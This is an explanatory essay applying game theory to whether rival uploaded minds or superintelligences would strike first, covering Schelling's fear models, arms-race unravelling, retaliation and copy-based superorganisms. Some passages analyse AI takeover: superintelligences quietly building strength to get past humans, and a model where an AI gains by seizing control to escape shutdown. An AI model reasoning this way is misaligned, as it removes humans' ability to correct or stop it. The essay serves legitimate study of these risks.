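# Would rival uploaded minds strike first? First-strike pressure, arms races and treaties among uploads and superintelligences

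## Uploaded minds and the terms of the problem

An upload is a human mind that runs as software on a computer that emulates a brain. None exists yet. Suppose there are two, A and B, on computers in different countries. Each can copy itself onto any machine it controls, thinks several times faster than a human, and can destroy the other's hardware with malicious code or missiles. They have no quarrel, and both would rather live in peace. But A cannot read B's mind to confirm this, and if B attacks first, A may not survive to retaliate.

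Does that situation push A to attack? The same question arises for three uploads or thirty, and for superintelligences, meaning agents that far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not they began as uploads. If the pressure is real, could a treaty, or a government over all the rivals, remove it?

### What it would take to make an upload

Whole brain emulation would produce an upload by copying a brain, without anyone needing to understand how the whole brain works. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting a program to a new computer, which requires understanding the language of the code but not how the program works. Copying a brain would require a good model of how each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) responds to its neighbours, and a scan that records every unit with its state and connections. Chalmers (2014),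 in *Mind Uploading*, also mentions a gradual route, in which artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece.

According to Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the scanning route requires researchers to record neurons firing in living tissue, trace the wiring in dead tissue, and fit a computer model to both. The model must also cover hormones, some cells other than neurons, and the rewiring by which a brain learns. No existing model includes all of this, even for a worm.

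The largest wiring diagram of a whole brain so far is that of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology estimates in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) that reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. A team at Fudan University simulated that number in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors, but Schons counts the result as basic. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, and the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. For its new "digital twin" of the human brain, Stanford will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of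 human* (2026). The twin will not be an upload, because that kind of imaging does not resolve single synapses.

Schons tentatively estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, provided that someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's. It could cost up to ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. The central cost estimate assumes that prices will fall, since Schons's extrapolation from current equipment costs puts the first human wiring diagram alone at about $100 billion. An older simulation, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), gave a 50% chance of success by 2064, assuming emulation ever succeeds. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, leave open the possibility that it never will.

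The first emulations would probably not be copies of particular people. Researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains, so Schons expects a generic human brain and regards transferring one person's memories and character as a further, more speculative step. This matters little for the question of first strikes, because A or B could equally be a generic emulation, provided it has aims and can act on them.

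### What a software mind can do

Hanson describes how an upload could copy itself. A machine would read its state and write it into new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy needs no childhood or training, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories can make computers and someone can pay for them.

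Hardware is therefore the limit, and it may be a severe one for uploads. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates that a digital mind could spread 12,000 copies of itself over a network of hacked personal computers. That figure assumes each copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, but Sotala cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for uploads. At the bottom of that range, a single upload would need the computing power of about eight such networks.

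A backup is a saved state that nobody is running. If an attack destroys an upload's computer, someone can start the latest backup on another machine, and the upload loses only what it has lived through since the save.

Uploads may also differ in speed. By Sotala's arithmetic, an upload that runs 10 percent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. How fast the first uploads would run depends on which part of the technology arrives last. In Sandberg's simulations, if computing power is the last obstacle, the first emulation needs hardware worth between a million and a billion dollars. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last and computers keep improving in the meantime, there may be enough computing power to run a great many emulations at once, or a few very fast ones. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names experimental data, ahead of hardware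 and algorithms, as the main barrier today, which points towards the second case. However, Schons estimates that even the crudest human-scale model would now need 20,000 graphics processors, and would still run slowly because the chips spend most of their time moving data.

An upload could also change itself. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines altering an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. Most of these changes would leave the mind impaired or ill, but an experimenter can try them on copies, keep the few that help and delete the rest. Sotala thinks self-modification may be harder for uploads than for AI systems designed from scratch, since people may learn to copy the brain before they understand it.

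### Players, payoffs and two games

Game theory reduces a conflict to a set of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A player is anything that decides as one unit. Here the players are the rivals, and a rival may be a single upload or a million copies that share their aims and act together. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Copying alone does not guarantee such unity. Hanson supposes that some families of copies would be very loyal and that others might fight constantly, and a family whose members fight each other counts as several players.

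The first case is a safe world, in which no attack can get through the other side's defences. A and B each choose to wait or to attack, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Peace is worth 3 to each, and a futile attack wastes resources worth 1. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

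If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by attacking. If B attacks, A still does better by waiting. Waiting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. The outcome in which both wait is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

If attacks can succeed, an upload that waits while its rival attacks loses everything and gets 0. If both attack, both survive badly damaged and get 1. Catching a peaceful rival unprepared might be worth 4, more than peace, if the attacker captures the rival's computers intact. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If the fighting wrecks the computers and ends a profitable trade between the two, a surprise attack might be worth only 2, less than peace, and the game is a stag hunt.

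| | Prisoner's dilemma: B waits | Prisoner's dilemma: B attacks | Stag hunt: B waits | Stag hunt: B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking gets A 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B attacks. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both players, so in the only equilibrium each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. Reassurance doesn't help, because A would do better to attack even if A were certain that B would wait.

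The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag only if every man keeps his post, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. The game has no dominant strategy. A does best to wait if B waits and to attack if B attacks, so there are two equilibria, one peaceful and one violent, and A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will attack with probability *p*, waiting brings 3(1 − *p*) on average and attacking brings 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, so A should wait if *p* is lower and attack if it is higher, even though A prefers peace to any other outcome in the table.

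The two games differ only in the payoff from a successful surprise attack, which the definition of an upload doesn't determine. That payoff depends on how much of the loser's property survives, what the two rivals could have gained from each other in peace, and how the attacker values being alone afterwards.

### Preemption, prevention and arms races

In the tables, A and B each choose once, at the same moment. Real rivals watch each other over months or years (or minutes, for fast uploads) and may have quite different reasons for striking on a given day.

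Suppose A detects code moving into position on its own network and concludes that B will attack within the hour. If A strikes first because it believes this, the strike is preemptive. Suppose instead that A knows B has no plan to attack anyone, but B doubles its stock of computers every month and within a year could crush A at will. A strike made for that reason is preventive. Students of war usually cite Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967 as a case of preemption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. The usual example of prevention is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

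The distinction matters because proof that B has no attack under way removes A's reason for preemption but not its reason for prevention. A can still worry about what B will be able to do next year, and what B may want to do by then.

In an arms race, each side adds to its strength in response to the other, without attacking. For example, A might respond to B's growth by buying more computers, and B might then do the same. The race may make a strike more or less tempting, and it can go on for decades without one.

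Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Shulman describes two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one of them made up of superorganisms, and calls the attack that would destroy either a "preemptive strike". Nothing in the example implies that the victim was about to attack, so the strike could equally be preventive or an act of conquest.

### Where the question came from

Later authors built on the picture of uploads in Hanson's 1994 essay, which was mainly about wages and population growth. Shulman added war, describing a contest between two armed powers, and also sketched how superorganisms might police a treaty. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg linked the danger to computer security, because emulation looks much less safe if attackers can easily steal the computers on which emulations run. In *Superintelligence*, published the same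 year, Nick Bostrom treated emulation as one of several routes to machine minds more capable than people, and asked whether the first project to build one would gain enough of a lead to dominate the rest.

Such a contest could end in what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. The agency could be one mind, a state that ruled the whole world, or a federation of uploads that could enforce its decisions on every member. An outcome is unipolar if one superintelligent agent holds power and multipolar if several do. Shulman argued that superorganisms would make a singleton, whether good or bad, easier to form.

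Much of the later formal work is about superintelligences, or simply AI systems, rather than uploads. One reason is that other forms of AI may come first, as 80,000 Hours notes in *Whole brain emulation*. It adds that even if emulations come first, people may go on to build more capable systems, so that the world passes through two dangerous transitions instead of one. The other reason is that the payoffs in a two-by-two table do not depend on whether a player began as a scanned brain, a trained network or a government, so a theorem about such a table holds for all of them. Copying, backups and speed affect the analysis only if they change the payoffs, the time each side has to decide, or the number of players.

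## Striking for fear of being struck

A stag hunt ends in violence only if somebody expects an attack. When both rivals prefer peace, it is not obvious why either would expect one. The economist Thomas Schelling examined whether fear itself could create that expectation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one.

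Suppose a householder confronts a burglar, and both would be glad for the burglar to leave. The burglar may still fire first because he believes the householder is about to shoot. He may also suspect that the householder believes the same of him, which would give the householder a reason to fire and the burglar another reason to fire first. The survivor could honestly claim self-defence, even though the other man was also acting in self-defence.

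Schelling deliberately left out the burglar who wants a fight, because he was interested in the case where each side prefers no shooting at all to even a successful surprise, so fear is the only motive. He noted that business partners face the same problem if each could run off with the firm's money, as do gang members if each could inform on the others. Two uploads that could erase each other's hardware would also face it if each prefers peace to an easy victory.

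### How much fear is enough

Whether A should strike depends on four payoffs. The table gives A's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles exchanged. Upload B is called "the rival" here because *B* also stands for one of the payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | *W* (both wait) | *S* (A suffers a strike) |
| **A strikes** | *F* (A strikes alone) | *B* (both strike) |

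Assume that *W* is greater than *F*, so that A prefers peace to a surprise attack of its own, and that *B* is greater than *S*, so that A would rather fight than sit still under attack. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that the rival will strike. On average, waiting brings (1 − *p*)*W* + *pS*, and striking brings (1 − *p*)*F* + *pB*. Striking is better when

*p*(*B* − *S*) > (1 − *p*)(*W* − *F*).

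The left side is what A saves by striking if an attack really is coming, weighted by the chance that it is. The right side is what A throws away if the rival would have kept the peace, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which A should strike:

*p* > (*W* − *F*) / ((*W* − *F*) + (*B* − *S*)).

Schelling stated the same rule in terms of odds. A should hold back as long as the odds of being attacked are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake.

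Suppose two superintelligences have aims that conflict so completely that only one can prevail in the end. Humans might still stop them both, but this is less likely if the two build up strength quietly before they fight each other. Let each payoff be a percentage chance of final victory. If both wait, they are sure to get past the humans and then have even chances, so *W* is 50. If both strike now, each has a 20 percent chance, and the humans probably win. If only one strikes, it has a 51 percent chance and its victim has a 10 percent chance.

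With these numbers, A does better by striking whether the rival waits (51 against 50) or strikes (20 against 10). The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so A would strike even if it had no fear of being struck. Both sides strike and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by waiting.

If *F* falls from 51 to 45 and nothing else changes, peace becomes A's best outcome and the game becomes a stag hunt. A should now strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 5/(5 + 10), or one third. The threshold is this low because A loses only 5 points by striking needlessly but 10 by waiting through a real attack. If the victim of a surprise attack had an 18 percent chance of victory instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 5/7, or about 71 percent.

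### Does an unanswered strike beat peace?

The choice between the two games therefore depends on an empirical question, whether *F* is greater than *W*. Game theory can't settle it, because *F* is an average over everything that might happen after a strike. Schelling considered a player who values victory in war above peace, but whose surprise attack may fail. Suppose that peace is worth 1, victory 1.2, defeat −1.2 and a war without surprise 0. If surprise always works, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If it works only half the time, a lone attack is worth 0.6 on average and suffering one is worth −0.6. The game is then a stag hunt, in which attacking is better only if the other side is more than 40 percent likely to attack. The game changes only because the attack is less reliable, and nobody has data on how reliable attacks on uploads would be.

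*W* is just as uncertain, since peace with a dangerous neighbour may not last. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works through a case in which the neighbour is humanity. An AI earns a reward of 1 at every step, values each later step 1 percent less than the one before, and runs a 1 percent risk per step that humans will shut it down for good. Continued cooperation is worth about 50. Seizing control brings an immediate loss but removes the risk, and is worth 99 minus that loss, so the AI gains by fighting unless the loss exceeds about 49 steps' reward. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who understand its incentives will move against it first. The calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. A substantial chance of failure would lower *F*, and could make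 cooperation the better choice.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws a similar line for two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In what it calls a trust game, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone. In its "preemption" world, the fear of falling behind outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and both race. The size of the winner's advantage and the states' uncertainty about the technology help determine which world they are in.

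### Can fear multiply by itself?

Suppose that *W* does exceed *F*. Schelling found that, in the simplest model, a slight suspicion does not grow with each round of "he thinks that I think", contrary to what the burglar story suggests.

He gave each player a small chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a misjudged payoff or an accident, and assumed that both players know both chances. Peace is worth 1, a lone attack 0.5, suffering a lone attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, which makes the threshold one half. If each has a 20 percent chance of lapsing, a player can expect 0.64 if both try to keep the peace and 0.4 if it attacks instead, so both try to keep the peace. Each can see that the other's risk of lapsing is too small to justify an attack, so neither has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear.

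If both chances are 80 percent, trying to keep the peace yields 0.04 and attacking yields 0.1, so both players attack. If only one player is that unreliable, the steadier one attacks in self-defence, and the unreliable one expects this and attacks too. The second and third layers of suspicion add nothing in any of these cases. Either the basic risk is enough to make a player strike, or fear does not change the risk.

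Schelling's model did produce a spiral once he added warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. When one side thinks an attack has become more likely, it sensibly acts on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival starts acting on weaker evidence too.

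Whether this settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of a mistaken launch for every point the other adds. If A's risk rises by one point, its rival's rises by half a point, A's then rises by another quarter, and the process levels off with A's risk up by about 1.33 points. If each side instead adds 1.2 points for every point the other adds, the increases grow each round until both sides are better off attacking. Both sides act rationally at every stage. They would be safer if both had rules that were slower to treat an ambiguous signal as an attack, but A can't see its rival's rules. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to the other's warning system.

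### When neither side knows the other's payoffs

The reassuring part of Schelling's result depends on both players knowing each other's payoffs and the risk of a lapse. Rival minds may know much less. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that the outcome can be very bad when players lack such knowledge.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how much expense or political trouble building would bring it, but knows only the range that the other might face. A government that would face very little will build no matter what it expects the other to do. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the same model can describe a decision to go to war. In that case, each possible rival has its own threshold for attacking, and A doesn't know which rival it is facing.

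For example, suppose A thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its rival is an aggressor that would attack in any case. Otherwise, the rival's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80 percent. The rival believes the same about A. Since the risk of attack is at least 1 percent, any player with a threshold below 1 percent will also attack, which raises the risk to 2.2 percent. Players with thresholds below 2.2 percent will then attack too, and the risk rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7, then 8.0. By the tenth step it is 31 percent, and by the sixteenth every possible player attacks. Even two uploads that would each have tolerated a 79 percent risk of attack go to war, because each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is an aggressor.

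The unravelling needs a particular spread of thresholds. When the gain from catching a peaceful rival off guard is tiny, Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every level of risk *x*, the share of possible players that would attack at that risk must be at least *x*. The example meets this condition. If every player except the 1 percent of aggressors had a threshold of at least 10 percent, a 1 percent risk would not lead any of the others to attack, and peace would be possible. Peace is also possible if both sides know roughly what the other's payoffs are, or if one side's payoffs are public. A rare aggressor is therefore dangerous mainly when the other players' thresholds run from low to high without a large gap.

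The argument also requires A to assume, at each step, that its rival has followed all the earlier steps. Human leaders may never reason that far, but superintelligences might, and in this case doing so would harm them.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, reached a related result without assuming that players vary much. In their model, both sides get the same benefit from peace, but each has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that benefit. Each side has two possible motives to attack, which they call predatory and preemptive. The predatory motive is how much a player would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent (*F* − *W*). The preemptive motive is how much it would save by attacking an opponent that is itself attacking (*B* − *S*). If both sides know the benefit exactly, peace is possible whenever the predatory motive is negative.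 With even a very small error in the estimates, peace between equals survives only if *W* − *F* is greater than *B* − *S*.

A player whose estimate falls exactly on the line between waiting and striking can't tell whether the rival's estimate is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it puts the chance of an attack at about one half. Peace can survive only if a player would still wait at those odds, so the threshold must be above one half. The stag hunt with *F* at 45 fails this test, since 50 − 45 is less than 20 − 10. Even the slightest disagreement about the value of peace therefore destroys its peaceful equilibrium. To pass, *F* would have to be below 40. If rivals can't measure the value of peace precisely, peace has to beat a surprise attack by a wide margin.

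### Taking turns and talking

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the two players move at the same time, without talking beforehand. Real rivals can usually watch each other for a while, and they can talk.

Suppose the payoffs are again 50, 45, 20 and 10, but A and its rival take turns and each sees what the other has done. If A has not attacked by the rival's last turn, the rival will wait, because 50 is more than 45. A can foresee this, so it waits too. War, which is also an equilibrium when the two choose simultaneously, is therefore not one when they take turns and know each other's payoffs.

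But taking turns also makes A more willing to strike if some risk remains. A strike on A's own turn always lands first, so it brings 45 whatever the rival was planning. Waiting brings 50(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, where *p* is now the chance that the rival will attack later. A now strikes if *p* is above one eighth, rather than one third. Small risks can add up to that. If each of the rival's turns carries a 2 percent chance of an accidental attack and six turns remain, waiting is worth about 45.4 to A, and A waits. If seven remain, waiting is worth about 44.7, and A strikes at once.

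Schelling found the same all-or-nothing pattern in his version with turns, where either nobody chooses to attack or whoever has the first turn attacks immediately. He added that the number of turns makes no difference if the total risk stays fixed. Fast uploads could make many decisions in a day, but this would make war more likely only if the risk of an accident depended on the number of decisions rather than the number of days.

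Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages with no direct effect on payoffs nearly always prevent the arms race, provided that the players who would arm in any case are rare enough. The messages work even though every player, including one that is about to attack, wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to promise peace. Each player announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to arm. The most peaceful players say "Dove", and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch someone unarmed. Those in between, who are nervous but not predatory, say "Hawk".

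Odd as it seems, a nervous player calls itself a hawk because it most wants to know what the other side will do, and sending "Hawk" lets it find out. If both sides send "Hawk", neither arms, since each has learned that the other is nervous and not predatory. If one sends "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both send "Dove", the peaceful players stay unarmed and the aggressive ones arm. Fear had spread through the nervous players, but they are no longer among those who send "Dove". A peaceful player that hears "Dove" still runs a small risk of meeting a liar, but the risk no longer grows step by step.

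The result has limits, some of which Baliga and Sjöström point out. In every equilibrium of this kind, a peaceful player that meets an aggressive one will sometimes be the only one to hold back. The same game has another equilibrium in which talk keeps the peace only about half the time, and it always has one in which the players ignore what is said. Talk doesn't help if a large first-strike advantage has made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and it can't fix a faulty warning system. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It shows that when states may slightly misperceive their situation, small errors can be enough to make cooperation fail, and in many cases communicating beforehand does not restore it.

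Communication weakens the case that a first strike is inevitable, but doesn't refute it. Exchanging messages may be enough if one mind doubts only whether its rival is peaceful, but if each also doubts how the other has understood the situation, the messages may provide no reliable reassurance.

### Retaliation

The most direct way to make a surprise attack less attractive is assured retaliation, which lowers *F* by ensuring that the victim can hit back hard after absorbing a first strike.

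In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone attacker has a 51 percent chance of victory. Suppose that the victim hits back with probability *r*, and that this leaves the attacker no better off than in a mutual attack, with 20. *F* is then 51 − 31*r*. A 4 percent chance of retaliation is enough to bring *F* below 50 and turn the game into a stag hunt. To pass Chassang and Padro i Miquel's stricter test, *r* must be above about 35 percent. The difference between the two figures is the extra chance of retaliation needed to deal with fear as well as greed.

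Retaliation can also raise *S*, if a victim that can hit back fares better than a helpless one. Suppose the victim always hits back, and each side ends with 20 no matter who fired first. The threshold is then 100 percent, and A gains nothing by going first even when it is sure an attack is coming. Schelling compared this to a gunfight. A revolver lets either man kill the other, so it is urgent to draw first. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back with a steady hand, neither would need to hurry.

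For this reason Schelling held that a balance of terror is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's means of striking back. He judged a force by how much of it would survive an attack, so 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. He concluded that each side should want the other's retaliatory weapons to be safe too, because a rival that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. A rival with missiles on undetectable submarines can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Uploads might keep hidden backups for the same purpose.

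*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be for a first strike to be worthwhile to the attacker. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* a loss the attacker suffers either way. The prize must be greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, it must be worth more than about 22 if the strike has a 90% chance of working, 120 if the chance is 50%, and 1,000 if it is 10%.

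The calming effect depends on retaliation deterring attack more than the fear of being struck encourages it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that larger arsenals can reduce the gains from a surprise attack and still make peace harder to keep. In the stag hunt with *F* at 45 and a threshold of one third, suppose both sides acquire weapons that lower *F* to 43 and *B* to 19, but lower *S*, the payoff of a side caught waiting, from 10 to 0. The threshold drops to 7/26, about 27 percent. A is now less tempted to attack a peaceful rival, but so much more afraid of being caught unprepared that it will strike on weaker suspicion. In their model, enough destructive power removes this problem, because both sides are ruined whoever strikes first. They suggest that nuclear weapons may deter for this reason, while semi-automatic guns can make a civil war more likely.

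To retaliate, a victim also has to know who attacked it, and malicious code may not leave a track as a missile does. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, model a defender that can signal how hard it would hit back but can't be sure who attacked it. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender does better by sending signals that lead to more attacks. A rival that expects to remain anonymous can largely discount the punishment, so *F* stays high even when the victim's weapons are intact. If there are several suspects, the victim might also punish the wrong one.

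The most serious doubt is whether the loser of the race could retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the race to artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people across most mental work, has no equivalent of the second strike, because the first to succeed will dominate everyone else in every domain. The loser would be left with close to nothing and no way to retaliate. This is a strong assumption, because the winner would have to neutralise every submarine and hidden computer before anyone could respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such disarming attacks could be thwarted by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But the paper adds that groundless worries about a first strike could still make states quick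 to attack in a crisis. A decides on its own estimates of *F* and *S*, so if it wrongly believes that its rival can disarm it, it may strike first even though its own retaliatory force would have survived.

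## What changes when the rivals can be copied

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker cares about the damage. For a country of ordinary people, losing most of the population is a catastrophe even if it wins the war. Shulman described an attacker that could treat the same loss as a temporary setback because it could recreate its population.

### Shulman's contest

Two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first completely destroys the other, but the victim's retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. One power consists of individuals who each care about their own survival, while the other is a superorganism whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

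Even a successful first strike is a disaster for the individuals, since each faces a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganism would also lose 90 percent of its members, but it already creates and deletes copies every day in its work, and it can use the spoils to build new hardware and fill it with new copies. Shulman concludes that the loss would be no worse for it than everyday deletion.

An example shows how much this changes. Suppose the individuals' payoffs are their percentage chances of staying alive: 100 for peace (*W*), 10 for striking alone (*F*), 5 if both sides strike at once (*B*), and 0 for suffering a strike (*S*). By the threshold formula, the individuals should strike only if they are about 95 percent sure that an attack is coming.

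The superorganism cares about something else, such as its eventual share of the world's computers. Peace is worth 50 to it. A lone strike eventually wins it everything, which is worth perhaps 95 after a deduction for the delay. With the same weapons and death toll as before, it now does better by attacking even a peaceful rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The delay could be short. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that an economy of uploads, or "ems", would double in size every few weeks. If hardware doubled every three weeks, a population cut to a tenth would recover in about ten weeks, assuming that a tenth of the factories, mines and power stations also survived.

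Shulman's example leaves open what the attacker would gain. If the first strike destroys the other power completely, it is unclear what spoils remain beyond land and raw materials. A strike that erased the enemy's minds but spared its machines would yield far more. The superorganism must also want the other half of the world. If it were content with its own half, *F* would be no higher than *W*, and it would have no reason to attack a peaceful neighbour. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more cautiously in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that some superorganisms, depending on their motives, may gain a military advantage from indifference to casualties, as long as they can recover and better achieve their aims.

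A rival could therefore still deter a superorganism by threatening those aims. If retaliation has a probability *q* of destroying every copy and every factory, a lone strike is worth 95(1 − *q*), which falls below 50 once *q* is above about 47 percent. A roughly even chance of total destruction therefore deters this attacker, even though the certain loss of 90 percent of its members doesn't. Bostrom and Shulman see a similar problem for criminal law, which relies on individuals fearing punishment. They suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals, or whoever created its members.

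### Would the copies agree to die?

Shulman's argument requires members who don't place great weight on the survival of their own copy. As evidence that some people might think this way, Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a "teletransporter" that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer said that the person dies. As Shulman acknowledges, the question concerns a person's successor. It doesn't cover a "copy-sibling", which is another copy of the same original. A member who dies in the retaliation may leave only copy-siblings behind.

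Some supporters of emulation believe that every branch becomes a distinct person at once and that ending it is a death, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, raises the same objection to ending copies. Each copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, so ending copies could cause serious conflict.

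But Shulman's argument doesn't require philosophers to agree, because a superorganism can start from a few unusual people. A respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would stay enthusiastic. Shulman adds that a copy could accept deletion without any special view of identity. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

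Competition might then favour such minds. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects strong selection against uploads that refuse to make short-lived copies of themselves. The uploads that remain might come to see their clan, all the copies of one original person, as what matters morally. They would probably still want at least one copy to survive. Oesterheld says the values of uploads are very difficult to predict, and expects more regulation than Hanson does, which would weaken this selection.

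Backups may make the premise less demanding than it looks. Hanson estimates uploads could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. An upload that cares only about itself might then accept the destruction of its computer, because it would lose a few minutes of memory and, on the figures above, wait up to ten weeks for a new machine. But it would have to trust the surviving tenth to pay for that machine. Such trust is more likely within a clan, and Hanson expects uploads to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. Hanson still thinks uploads would fear war for its destruction, even if they need not fear death.

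### Hanson's objections

The superorganism's members must also keep the same aims. Shulman proposes testing a saved version of an upload in staged situations and inspecting its software until its loyalties are clear. Copies of that version would work for a short time and then be replaced by fresh copies before experience could change their values.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson doubted that this would be worthwhile on a large scale. Loyalty is usually weaker in large units than in small ones. Values are shared more within a firm or team than within a nation, and more within a single brain than across a species. Hanson also questioned whether a mind's values are stored in a small file that an operator can copy everywhere unchanged. If the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift too, and finding and removing the differences could take a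 lot of work. Parts with identical values can still coordinate poorly.

Frequent replacement also discards knowledge, because a fresh copy lacks what its predecessor learned. Shulman allows for saving a new version after a copy has learned something useful, which preserves one line of experience. But if a thousand copies learn a thousand different jobs, there may be no easy way to combine what they know in one mind. Hanson therefore expects a superorganism run from a single version to innovate less than its competitors.

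Hanson's alternative is ordinary contract and property law. A copy could agree, before it is created, to start life with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads will need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other clans, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort. If Hanson is right, uploads could get most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values without sharing values.

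Some of these objections have replies. Parts of a software society can exchange what they learn almost instantly, so they needn't drift apart like isolated species, and a large group can tolerate a few dissenters. Shulman also argues that a country that allowed self-sacrificing uploads might quickly outgrow and overpower countries that banned them. That would require self-sacrifice to raise productivity a lot, which Hanson disputes.

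Hanson has a good case against superorganisms that span a civilisation, but Shulman's contest requires only a group large enough to control the weapons and stay in power after using them. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one intensively trained upload would coordinate a bit more easily, and an army or a police force could consist of such workers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that peace between countries might become harder to keep if governments could reliably prevent popular revolts against a war. A loyal clan in the right posts could give a government that power, even if most of its subjects were individuals who feared death.

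Hanson's contracts might also produce soldiers who have agreed in advance to die. Identical values alone are not enough to produce them. As a commenter on Hanson's post observed, uploads that all believe the individual comes first would make a poor superorganism.

### When the rivals are copies of each other

The copies discussed so far have all been on one side, but two rival powers might also run copies of the same person, particularly if few people have been scanned. Sandberg suggests that this could happen if scanning is the last part of the technology to arrive, since developers might then use a few brains as templates for many emulations.

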